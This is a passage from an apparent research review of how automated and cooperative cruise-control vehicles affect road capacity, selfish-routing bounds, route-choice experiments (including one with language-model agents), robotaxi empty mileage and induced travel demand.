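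The comparison with the observed cars overstates the platoon's advantage, because the observed cars started from a standstill while the imagined platoon is already moving at full speed. The first driver in Santa Clarita took 3.47 seconds after the light turned green to enter the intersection. A real platoon that had stopped at a red light would lose time in the same way.

Lioris and colleagues also analyze three queueing models and simulate a network with 16 intersections. They assume that every light discharges cars at two or three times the usual rate, and find that the network can then carry two or three times the traffic with the same signal timing and delays. This is useful evidence about networks, but it does not show whether cars can keep the short headways assumed. That distinction is easy to miss in *Improving Urban Traffic Throughput with Vehicle Platooning* (2020), which cites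 a prediction that platoons could double urban throughput and adds that a simulation confirmed it.

The threefold figure also concerns intersections rather than roads. At a typical intersection, eight lanes could each deliver 1,900 cars an hour, but cars from only two of them can safely go at once, so at most 3,800 of the 15,200 cars get through. Lioris and colleagues conclude that shorter headways between the lights would not increase a city network's capacity. The BPR formula does not include traffic lights, so applying the figure to road capacity is hard to justify.

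In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (2014), Milanés, Shladover and colleagues fitted four Infiniti M56 cars with radios and a new controller and drove them on a public highway among other traffic, at 25.5 to 29.5 metres per second. The cars held a time gap of 0.6 seconds. The shortest gap allowed by the factory cruise control in the same cars was 1.1 seconds.

A gap of 0.6 seconds is a time headway of about 0.8 seconds at these speeds, which gives Pedarsani's projected 4,500 vehicles an hour. Milanés and colleagues did not measure human drivers, so for the human rate Pedarsani uses the manual's 1,900, the rate at which a queue leaves a green light. His ratio of 2.4 therefore compares automated cars on a highway with human drivers at a traffic light. A freeway lane with human drivers carries 2,400 cars an hour under ideal conditions, which would lower the ratio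 to 1.9.

Engineers have also made cars follow at gaps much shorter than 0.6 seconds, though nobody sells such a system for ordinary roads. In 1997, eight automated cars drove at 60 miles per hour with gaps of 16 feet, about 0.18 seconds, and steered by magnetic markers in the road. Compared with people who keep a gap of 1.5 seconds, the ratio is about 4.6, above the range of 1 to 4 that Lazar and colleagues expect.

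### Commuters with and without cruise control

The best comparison of human driving, adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its radio-linked version, cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), comes from a field test by California PATH, a transport research programme at Berkeley. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2011) reports the test. The researchers lent 16 commuters a car with factory ACC for 13 days and asked them to leave the ACC off on two of those days. The commuters then drove a second car with CACC behind a car driven by the research team.

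The manual driving included 712 stretches in which one car followed another, at an average speed of 24.4 metres per second. The table gives the average time gaps. The other columns are calculated using that speed and a car length of five metres.

| Mode | Mean time gap | Road per vehicle | Vehicles per lane and hour | Ratio to manual ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1.64 s | 45.0 m | 1,950 | 1 |
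| ACC | 1.54 s | 42.6 m | 2,060 | 1.06 |
| CACC | 0.71 s | 22.3 m | 3,930 | 2.02 |

The capacities are close to those in the simulations that Shladover and colleagues review, where capacity rises from 2,000 to almost 4,000 vehicles an hour. Shladover also worked on the field test, so the agreement is not an independent check.

The manual average depends on what counts as following. Nowakowski and colleagues included every stretch of more than five seconds in which the car ahead was less than four seconds away, so some drivers were probably not trying to keep up with it. Drivers spent more than 70 per cent of the following time at gaps of 1.6 seconds or less. If the true manual average in dense traffic is 1.4 seconds, the ratio for CACC drops from 2.02 to 1.75.

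With ACC, the drivers could choose headways of 1.1, 1.6 or 2.2 seconds. Nine used the shortest setting most, three the middle one and four the longest. The researchers encouraged them to try all three, and the system returned to the longest setting whenever a driver switched it on, so regular owners might settle on somewhat shorter gaps. Even if everybody chose 1.1 seconds, the ratio would only be 1.4.

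With CACC, eight drivers mostly used a gap of 0.6 seconds, seven used 0.7, and one woman stayed at 1.1. This is good evidence that people will accept short gaps, though the conditions were favourable. A researcher sat in the car, and the drivers could not overtake the lead car. They may also have chosen short gaps to keep other cars from cutting in. Both systems worked only above 35 miles per hour, and most commutes ran against the main flow of traffic.

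CACC also worked only behind that one lead car, and the driver had to switch it off if another car cut in. The ratio of 2 therefore applies to the autonomous-leader model, in which a vehicle follows closely only behind another equipped one. Most of the theorems and worked examples use the any-leader model, which would need cars that can follow any vehicle at 0.6 seconds. None of these tests includes such a car. The measured ratio for an automated car behind an ordinary one is 1.06.

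A person can drive the car in front, though. In one of the tests by Milanés and colleagues, a person drove the lead car while its radio transmitted its movements to the car behind. Putting transmitters in human-driven cars could bring the two capacity models closer together without changing how people drive.

The radio also affects stability. Milanés and colleagues drove the same sequence of speed changes with both systems. With the factory ACC at a headway of 1.1 seconds, the lead car braked at 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity), while the fourth car braked at 0.3 g and its response lagged by close to 15 seconds. With CACC at 0.6 seconds, the fourth car braked more gently than the first. Calvert and van Arem (2020) later tested CACC platoons in traffic on a main urban road, and these also kept shorter time headways than human drivers.

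### Commercial cruise control at low speed

City traffic is slower than the traffic in the California tests. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues drove ten cars of seven brands in a line at 30 to 60 km/h on a Hungarian proving ground for *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (2021). They extracted 340 periods of at least ten seconds in which one car followed another.

At 30 km/h, the time gap could exceed 2 seconds on the shortest setting and 4 seconds on the longest. The differences between cars shrank as speed rose. At 30 km/h, an automated car with a gap of 2 seconds takes up 21.7 metres of road, 24 per cent more than the 17.5 metres taken up by a person who keeps 1.5 seconds. People may also lengthen their time gaps at low speed, which would narrow the difference. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the time gap of one ACC system below 60 km/h did not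 differ significantly from the values researchers usually report for people. Neither set of gaps would increase road capacity.

The ten cars took between 1 and 1.5 seconds to respond to a change in speed. On the shortest headway setting, a disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. It stayed about the same on the medium setting and shrank to about half on the longest. On a second track with slopes and curves, the terrain alone started a wave. The first car slowed to 26 km/h after a dip, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h.

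Drivers of cars with commercial ACC therefore face a trade-off that the delay formula leaves out. The short setting uses less road in steady traffic but amplifies every disturbance, while the long setting smooths traffic but uses more road than a human driver would. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe other researchers' tests of seven 2018 model-year cars, all of which amplified disturbances on every setting.

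ACC counts as a comfort feature, and vehicle rules do not usually consider its effect on traffic, so carmakers have no obligation to improve that effect. Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require that automated systems not disrupt traffic flow. Headways, which already depend on what carmakers think their customers will accept, would then also depend partly on regulation.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis drive without a human at the wheel, so they are the closest vehicles on the road to the autonomous vehicles in the theory. Their makers' priorities suggest ordinary or long headways. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that safety, reliability, regulation and comfort have shaped the industry more than traffic efficiency has. The newest driving software mostly learns to imitate human driving, and a system that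 does this well will also reproduce human headways.

The limited public recordings fit this expectation. *FollowNet* (2023) compares how vehicles follow one another in five driving datasets. The automated cars in Lyft's recordings keep a longer time gap than the vehicles in any other dataset, including those of human drivers. The cars in recordings by Waymo, the largest source of public robotaxi data, keep the smallest distance, but they mostly drive slowly on city streets, where a short distance can still be a long time gap.

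Averages from such datasets are hard to compare because studies use different cutoffs. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025), which combines Waymo and Lyft data with three datasets of human driving, includes time headways of up to 25 seconds, while Nowakowski and colleagues included only gaps of up to 4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a headway of 25 seconds puts the car in front 250 metres away. Capacity depends on the gaps that drivers keep when the road is full, and averages over light traffic are a poor guide to those gaps.

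The Waymo data consist of 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, about 574 hours in all. The clips have not changed since 2021, so they reflect the software of that year or earlier. Waymo also smooths the recorded movements, which hides delays at traffic lights and sudden braking.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues checked the Waymo data against their own recordings. In January 2023, they filmed one company's driverless taxis in Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, from a helicopter with a high-resolution camera. They compared how the taxis left traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes. In all three respects, the behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in the Waymo data, which contain too few short headways. A model fitted only to the Waymo data may therefore exaggerate how much road space robotaxis need. Zhang, Chung and colleagues note that the comparison is not controlled, since the cities,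 years and measuring methods differ.

At traffic lights in Phoenix, when one of two successive vehicles was a robotaxi, they left about 2 seconds apart. That corresponds to 1,800 vehicles an hour, slightly below the manual's figure for human drivers and far below the 4,800 for the hypothetical platoon. All the other vehicles were human-driven, so the footage does not show how closely one robotaxi would follow another. It is also nearly four years old, and the operators have since changed their software.

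In 2026, Lyu and colleagues fitted models to recorded trajectories. In these models, automated vehicles need more room than human drivers at low speed, which agrees with Ciuffo and colleagues' results, although the two studies used different vehicles and methods.

### How many vehicles it takes

The field tests had between two and ten equipped cars, too few to fill a lane. Estimates of how capacity rises with the share of autonomous vehicles therefore come from formulas and simulations, and they vary widely. Ciuffo and colleagues mention a simulation from 2001 in which driver assistance in 20 per cent of vehicles removed almost all congestion. Lazar and colleagues cite six freeway simulations from 2002 to 2014 and conclude that a large gain in capacity requires a high share of autonomous vehicles.

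Much of the disagreement comes from how studies simulate the cars. According to Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2017), most simulations of ACC and CACC use simplified models that do not reflect the responses of real vehicles. Milanés and colleagues similarly criticize older theoretical studies for leaving out the delay in factory systems' responses, which made ACC look far more stable than it is.

The two capacity models give a rough idea of the shares involved. With the ratio of 2 from the California test, these are the autonomous shares at which capacity has risen by a given amount:

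| Rise in capacity | Follows any vehicle closely | Follows only equipped vehicles closely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 43% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 67% | 82% |

The right-hand column describes the cars in the test. On these figures, about two in five vehicles would need the equipment for a lane to carry a tenth more traffic. ACC without radio has a ratio of 1.06, so it would raise capacity by only 6 per cent even if every car had it.

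Lioris and colleagues work through a similar case for their queue of 12 cars. If two cars are human-driven, and a platoon must start with an equipped car, four of the 11 headways are 2 seconds and seven are 0.75 seconds. The average is 1.2 seconds, so 1.67 times as many cars get through the light as when all the drivers are human. If all 12 cars are equipped, the figure is 2.67 times, so the two human drivers remove more than half of the gain.

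Shortening the time gap of automated vehicles also helps less in mixed traffic. Haris and Roncoli varied this gap in a street grid where 45 per cent of vehicles were automated, and the rate at which vehicles crossed the intersections changed much less than it would have with automated vehicles only. In their model, a human-driven vehicle takes up 30 metres and an automated one 12.5 metres. Cutting the automated vehicle's time gap from 0.9 to 0.6 seconds reduces its space to 10 metres. By a simple average of these lengths, that raises capacity by 25 per cent if all vehicles are automated but by only 5 per cent if 45 per cent are, because human-driven vehicles still take up most of the road.

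In simulations of a circular road by Lyu and colleagues, automated vehicles increased flow at medium and high speeds but not in jams. Once the ring was congested, flow was lowest when all the vehicles were automated. When the automated vehicles drove in clusters, flow fell more steeply beyond the critical density, and slow-moving waves persisted. More automation can therefore raise a road's peak flow and also worsen its jams. The theorems on the price of anarchy leave out jammed roads, so they account only for the higher peak.

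The California Department of Transportation's summary of Pedarsani's project suggests field-testing the simulated capacities. Such a test would need enough equipped cars to make up a large part of the traffic in a busy lane.

### From time gaps to $k$

The price-of-anarchy bounds need the ratio of road space, $k$, while measurements usually give time gaps. For a vehicle of length $\ell$ at speed $v$, with a human time gap $g_H$ and an automated one $g_A$, the ratio is

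$$k = \frac{\ell + v\,g_H}{\ell + v\,g_A}.$$

Vehicle length brings $k$ closer to 1, and the effect is stronger at lower speeds. Gaps of 1.5 and 0.6 seconds have a ratio of 2.5, but $k$ approaches this value only at very high speeds. For a five-metre car, $k$ is 50/23, or 2.2, at 30 metres per second and 24.5/12.8, or 1.9, at 13 metres per second.

The table gives the ratio for the gaps in the California tests and for a 2-second gap, assuming human drivers always keep a 1.5-second gap. When the ratio is below 1, the automated vehicle needs more road than the human-driven one.

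| Automated time gap | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 13 m/s (47 km/h) | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s (shortest CACC setting) | 2.17 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| 0.71 s (average choice with CACC) | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 s (shortest ACC setting) | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 1.54 s (average choice with ACC) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 s | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 2.2 s (longest ACC setting) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

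If automated cars keep a 2-second gap at 30 metres per second, the asymmetry reverses. Each automated car takes up 65 metres and each human-driven car 50, so the degree of asymmetry is 1.3 in favour of the human driver. The theory applies equally well in this case, but automation lowers capacity.

For the ACC in the field test, with a $k$ of 1.06, the price of anarchy is proved to be at most 1.36 for straight-line delays and 2.30 for delays of degree 4, barely above the 1.33 and 2.15 for human drivers alone. For the CACC, with a $k$ of about 2, the limits are 2 and about 35. How much automation could widen the gap between selfish and optimal routing therefore depends largely on whether cars communicate by radio.

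Several of the more reassuring theorems depend on uniform asymmetry, which can hold only approximately in a network with both motorways and streets. If the time gaps are constant, though, $k$ differs little between roads. In the first row, it is 2.2 on the motorway and 1.7 on a slow street. Most of the uneven networks in which automation lengthens journeys require much larger differences.

Mehr and Horowitz bounded the price of vehicle autonomy by 4/3 for straight-line delays and 2.15 for delays of degree 4, but only for uniform asymmetry. Their proof compares old and new loads on one road at a time, so it also holds when $k$ differs from road to road, as long as automated vehicles never take up more room than human-driven ones. This makes the much larger bounds derived from the price of anarchy for uneven savings unnecessary.

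The guarantee fails if automated vehicles need more room than human-driven ones on some road, and the low-speed measurements suggest that such roads may exist. Suppose automated cars keep a headway of 0.6 seconds on a motorway at 30 metres per second and 2 seconds on a street at 8 metres per second, while human drivers keep 1.5 seconds on both. A human-driven car then takes up 2.17 times as much room as an automated one on the motorway, but an automated car takes up 1.24 times as much room as a human-driven one on the street. This is two-sided asymmetry, the case with the worst known examples.

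Suppose one unit of human-driven traffic and one unit of automated traffic choose between the two roads. The delay is $2.17x + y$ on the motorway and $1.76(x + 1.24y)$ on the street, where $x$ is the human-driven flow and $y$ the automated flow on that road. If the human drivers take the motorway and the automated cars take the street, both delays are about 2.17, nobody can gain by switching, and the total is 4.35. If the two groups trade places, the delays are 1 and 1.76 and the total is 2.76. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 1.58, and the proved limit at this $k$ is 2.19. Real roads have a free-flow time, which this example omits, so a real pair with these headways would have a lower ratio.

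## Experiments and surveys on route choice and travel

Besides depending on the ratio $k$, the theorems assume that every vehicle takes the quickest route for its own user and that the number of trips stays the same when roads get faster. Laboratory experiments support the first assumption fairly well for human drivers, but someone other than the traveller may choose an automated car's route. The second assumption has less support, since households with a chauffeur travelled much more than usual and robotaxis drive almost half their miles without a passenger.

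### Braess's network in the laboratory

Most of these experiments put 18 people at separate computers and ask them, round after round, to choose a route from O to D through either A or B. On the roads from O to A and from B to D, each user pays 10 points times the number of people on that road. The other two roads always cost 210. Players earn a fixed allowance minus the cost of their journey. At equilibrium half the group goes each way, and everybody pays 300. If the experimenters add a free link from A to B, the equilibrium is for all 18 to use it, and everybody pays 360. A player who alone switched back to an old route would pay 390.

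*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) found that people with money at stake converge on these routes even though their earnings drop sharply. Six groups of American students played both networks for 40 rounds each. Three groups started with the link and three without it, and the order made no difference. By the last round with the link, everybody used it.

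Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, repeated the test with eight groups of Japanese students, who played 40 rounds without the link, 40 with it and 40 without it again. Each of the 144 students earned less with the link. The number who preferred the network with the link fell from 83 before they tried it to 10 afterwards.

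Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a harder network, which had four routes at first and six after two free links were added. Ten groups of 18 played each version for 60 rounds. Half the groups saw everybody's choices and earnings after each round. The other half saw only how many people had shared their roads and what they had paid, which is closer to real driving.

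In both experiments a planner's best routing is easy to calculate, so the price of anarchy can be compared with what people did. These are the results with the links open:

| Groups | Cost at equilibrium | Average cost observed | Lowest possible average | Price of anarchy | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues, control groups | 360 | 353 | 298 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, full information | 240 | 233 | 190 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
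| Gisches and Rapoport, own route only | 240 | 227 | 190 | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The observed ratios are slightly below the theoretical ones, partly because the averages include early rounds, when people were still learning. In the last ten rounds of the harder network, 15 or 16 of the 18 players used the new routes. People with less information learned more slowly and so earned 11 per cent more.

Individual players' route choices settled down much less than the totals did. In a group that Gisches and Rapoport call typical, one player never changed route within either network, while four others switched almost every round. The totals still matched the theory, which is all the theory requires.

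In *Network architecture and traffic flows*, Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009) improved roads in networks of parallel roads like those Pigou described, and found that travellers' adjustments undermined the short-term gains. The theory predicts the same for the two parallel roads with $k=4$.

These conditions favour equilibrium, because the same small group faces the same choice dozens of times, with known costs and no accidents or weather. More importantly, every player takes up the same amount of road. The experiments therefore do not show which equilibrium people would reach in mixed traffic, where there can be several.

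### AI agents among the choosers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had people and language models play a game together with two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of travellers who use it. If travellers split evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes, which is both the equilibrium and the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1.

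Twelve groups of 20 people had an average travel time of about 62 minutes over 40 rounds, roughly what they would have got by tossing coins. Some players regularly took the road that had been less crowded the day before and others regularly avoided it, and the two habits roughly cancelled out. In a questionnaire after the rounds in which players saw the previous day's travel times, 35 people said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 62 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch.

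Groups of 50 agents, all running on the same small OpenAI model, did much worse. They averaged 71 minutes when given the previous day's travel times and 64 when given a tip naming the less crowded road. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that many drivers might follow the tip, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents stayed on one road to avoid the crowd they expected on the other. The total travel time was then 1.58 times the lowest possible. This ratio can exceed the game's price of anarchy, which is 1, because the outcome is not an equilibrium. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did so in 100 rounds.

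The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes in two other model families. The OpenAI model averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it reasoned before answering. But a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people noticed the empty road and took it 91 per cent of the time. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Five people could not balance 15 agents that mostly moved together, so the average for the whole group was 71 minutes.

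These agents were given a text prompt that asked them to consider how others might react, whereas a car's navigation software compares travel times. Still, cars from one maker would also run the same software on the same traffic data, so their mistakes could coincide in a way that human drivers' mistakes do not.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 human drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced a third of them with autonomous cars that learn routes by trial and error. These cars cut their travel times by up to 5 per cent. Whenever their goal included their own speed, they were faster than the simulated human drivers.

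### Who picks the route

In the cars used in the headway tests, the driver picks the route and the automation controls only speed and following distance. The assumption that drivers choose routes selfishly is therefore as good for these cars as for ordinary ones.

Drivers with a navigation app usually accept the route the app calculates as quickest. This should bring traffic closer to equilibrium, but better information does not always shorten journeys. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, 12 groups of 12 people chose routes with and without live information on a network designed to show this effect, and the information raised total travel costs in most groups.

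The owner of a private self-driving car would name a destination and let the software choose the route. The software could be set to find the quickest one, but a passenger who can sleep or work may prefer a smoother or cheaper route to one that saves three minutes. When the car drives home empty, it has no passenger who needs to arrive quickly.

In a robotaxi, the operator's software picks the route, but passengers have some influence because they choose whether to ride. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* includes this choice in its model, so some people do not travel if the routes on offer are too slow or too expensive. The model's benchmarks also include riders who accept a journey that takes up to some multiple of the quickest time, which a strictly selfish driver would never do.

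### Fleets that count their own delay

A company with thousands of cars violates Lazar and colleagues' assumption that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, because its cars delay one another. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) uses the term "Cournot-Nash controller" for an operator that minimizes only its own vehicles' total travel time.

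Let $c_e$ be the delay on road $e$, $f_e$ the total flow, and $y_e$ the flow of the company's autonomous cars. When deciding whether to send one more car down the road, the three kinds of decision-maker count different costs:

$$\text{selfish driver: } c_e, \qquad \text{company: } c_e + y_e\frac{\partial c_e}{\partial y_e}, \qquad \text{planner: } c_e + f_e\frac{\partial c_e}{\partial y_e}.$$

A company with few cars on a road behaves there almost like a selfish driver, while one that owns all the cars behaves like a planner.

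Take the two parallel roads with $k=4$ again, where the upper road always takes 1 and the lower one takes $(4x+y)/3$. Suppose that one company runs the whole unit of autonomous vehicles. The half unit of human drivers stays on the lower road as long as it takes less than 1. If the company sends $y$ of its cars there too, their total delay is

$$y\,\frac{2+y}{3} + (1-y),$$

which is smallest at $y = 1/2$. The lower road then takes 0.83, and the total delay for everybody is 1.33, compared with 1.50 when all vehicles are selfish. A planner who controls only the autonomous vehicles could reach 1.31. If two companies share the autonomous traffic equally, the total is 1.37, and as the number of companies grows it returns to 1.50.

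The company's passengers benefit less than the human drivers, who make no sacrifice. The passengers' average journey takes 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the human drivers. Half of the passengers take the slow road so that the other half can travel faster, and a company that competes on speed may find this hard to sell.

Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010) proved that, when every vehicle takes the same space, large players never cause more total delay than selfish drivers on networks with one origin, one destination, and roads joined end to end and side by side. The usual limits on the price of anarchy therefore still apply on these networks. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) proves, under further assumptions, that the price of anarchy on parallel roads never rises as a fleet's share of traffic grows. It also cites work in which fleets make traffic less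 efficient when there are several origins and destinations.

For example, two identical roads each have a delay equal to their flow. One unit of a company's cars can use only the first road, one unit of other people's cars can use only the second, and the company has two more units that can use either. If each car took its fastest route, the flexible cars would split evenly, giving a delay of 2 on each road and the lowest possible total delay, 8. The company can reduce its total delay by moving a quarter of a unit from the first road to the second, because more of its cars are on the first. Its total falls from 6 to 5.875, but the other drivers' total rises from 2 to 2.25, and the overall total rises to 8.125.

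A company could also want to slow other people down, perhaps to make driving less attractive than its service. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I* (2025) works out the best strategy for a fleet with this aim when there are two routes. The fleet sends all its cars down one route, chosen at random, and travel times on both routes vary widely.

Laboratory results for large players resemble those for single drivers. In *Distributed Decisions in Networks*, Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2014) gave each participant several units of traffic to divide among routes. The participants' choices approached the equilibrium for large players, and Braess's paradox still appeared clearly.

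### Travelling with a chauffeur

The best evidence on the number of trips comes from experiments that use a hired driver to imitate a self-driving car. The pilot, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay area 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within a week, and tracked their travel during that week and in the weeks before and after. Trips and vehicle miles rose considerably during the chauffeur week.

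The larger study, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, lent chauffeurs to 43 households in the Sacramento region for one or two weeks. Trips rose by 25 per cent, and in 85 per cent of the extra trips the chauffeur was alone in the car. Vehicle miles rose by 60 per cent, and more than half of the increase came from these chauffeur-only trips. Public transport trips fell by 70 per cent, ride-hailing by 55, cycling by 38 and walking by 10. The increase in miles was largest among people who had trouble getting around and households that had relied less on cars, and smallest among families with children and those who already drove a lot.

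The 60 per cent figure is rough. The US Department of Transportation's *A Study Utilizing a Chauffeur Service to Mimic Fully Automated Vehicle Travel* (2023) describes the sample as small. The figure may be too high because a household that has a chauffeur for a week has reason to save up errands for it, and doesn't have to buy the self-driving car. It may be too low because some people feel awkward about sending a human driver on trivial errands, and a two-week trial is too short for people to respond by moving to a more distant suburb. The 43 households were also too few to slow Sacramento's traffic, whereas if everyone drove 60 per cent more, congestion would discourage some of the extra trips.

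### Robotaxis without passengers

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) measures empty mileage in real service, using the reports Waymo must file with California's regulator. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars had a passenger for 54 per cent of those miles. The share was 36 per cent in the first month and has stayed between 55 and 57 per cent since mid-2025, although the service has kept growing. An average trip carried about 1.4 passengers.

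The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* reports that Waymo drove 51.5 per cent of its miles empty in January 2024 and 44.3 per cent in September 2025, and notes how much of this came from cars waiting for a trip. Zoox, a much smaller operator, drove 56.7 per cent of its miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks the California filings.

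Human ride-hailing drivers also cover many of their miles empty, more than 40 per cent by one estimate that Abdelhalim cites, so robotaxis that replace them add little traffic. Those that replace private cars add a lot, about 1.8 miles of driving for every mile with a passenger. Because the public data are monthly totals and the operators have redacted most of the rest, it is unclear whether the empty miles fall in the rush hour, when they would delay others, or late at night, when they would not.

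### How extra trips use up the capacity

In the any-leader model, an autonomous vehicle counts as $1/k$ of a human-driven one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of households switch to automated cars and then drive 1.6 times as far, the load on the roads, measured in human-driven cars, changes from 1 to

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{1.6\,\alpha}{k}.$$

It falls only if $k$ is above 1.6, or above 1.8 for robotaxis that replace private cars. With the average gap from the Californian test of radio-linked cruise control, $k$ is 1.9 on a motorway at 108 km/h but 1.6 on a street at 29 km/h.

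The table gives the load when each automated car is driven 60 per cent more. Its last column uses the autonomous-leader model, which fits that test. Values above 1 mean more congestion than before.

| Households that switch | Headways of ordinary adaptive cruise control ($k=1.06$) | Radio-linked, follows any car closely ($k=2$) | Radio-linked, follows only equipped cars closely ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
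| 20% | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the roads are more crowded than at the start until about 65 per cent of households have switched. In the first column, crowding only increases as households switch. The table assumes that the extra driving is spread over the day and the network in the same way as existing driving, and that people do not drive less when roads fill up. Both assumptions probably make the high figures too high.

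### Why total delay no longer measures welfare

When the number of trips is fixed, as Mehr and Horowitz assume, less total delay means travellers are better off on average. This no longer holds when the number of trips can change.

Suppose there is a single road whose delay in hours equals its flow $q$. People differ in how much they want to travel, and the last of $q$ travellers would accept a journey of up to $1.5 - 0.5q$ hours. With human drivers, one unit of traffic travels and each journey takes an hour. Now replace all the cars with autonomous ones that need half the space, so that the delay is $q/2$. If nobody made extra trips, journeys would take half an hour. But new travellers join until

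$$\frac{q}{2} = 1.5 - 0.5q, \qquad\text{so } q = 1.5,$$

and journeys take 45 minutes. Extra trips have used up half of the time saving.

Total delay has risen from 1 to 1.125, although every earlier traveller saves 15 minutes and the new ones are better off travelling. Measured by the price of vehicle autonomy, this would be a loss of 12.5 per cent. Net benefit, which is the longest journey time each traveller would have accepted minus the actual time, summed over all travellers, rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

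The price of anarchy fails in a different way. With only one road there are no routes to choose between, so it is 1 with both human drivers and autonomous vehicles, even though travellers ignore the delay they cause when they decide whether to travel. A planner who could limit the number of trips would allow 0.6 units with human drivers and 1 unit with autonomous vehicles, for net benefits of 0.45 and 0.75. Selfish travel achieves 56 per cent and 75 per cent of those benefits. A planner who only minimized total delay would cancel every trip, making the denominator of the price of anarchy zero.

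The same problem can make harm look smaller than it is. In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson adds the connecting road to Braess's original network and lets the number of trips respond. The cost of a journey rises from 70.14 to 80.00, and traffic falls from 3.66 to 3.33 units. The cost per journey therefore rises by 14 per cent, but the total cost rises by only about 4 per cent because it leaves out the trips people no longer make.

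Even with a fixed number of trips, total delay is summed over vehicles, not people, so an empty robotaxi delayed for an hour adds as much as a car carrying a family. Waymo's vehicles carry an average of 1.4 passengers on 54 per cent of their miles and none on the rest, or about 0.75 passengers per vehicle overall. Sending the empty cars on longer routes could therefore increase total delay and still save people time.
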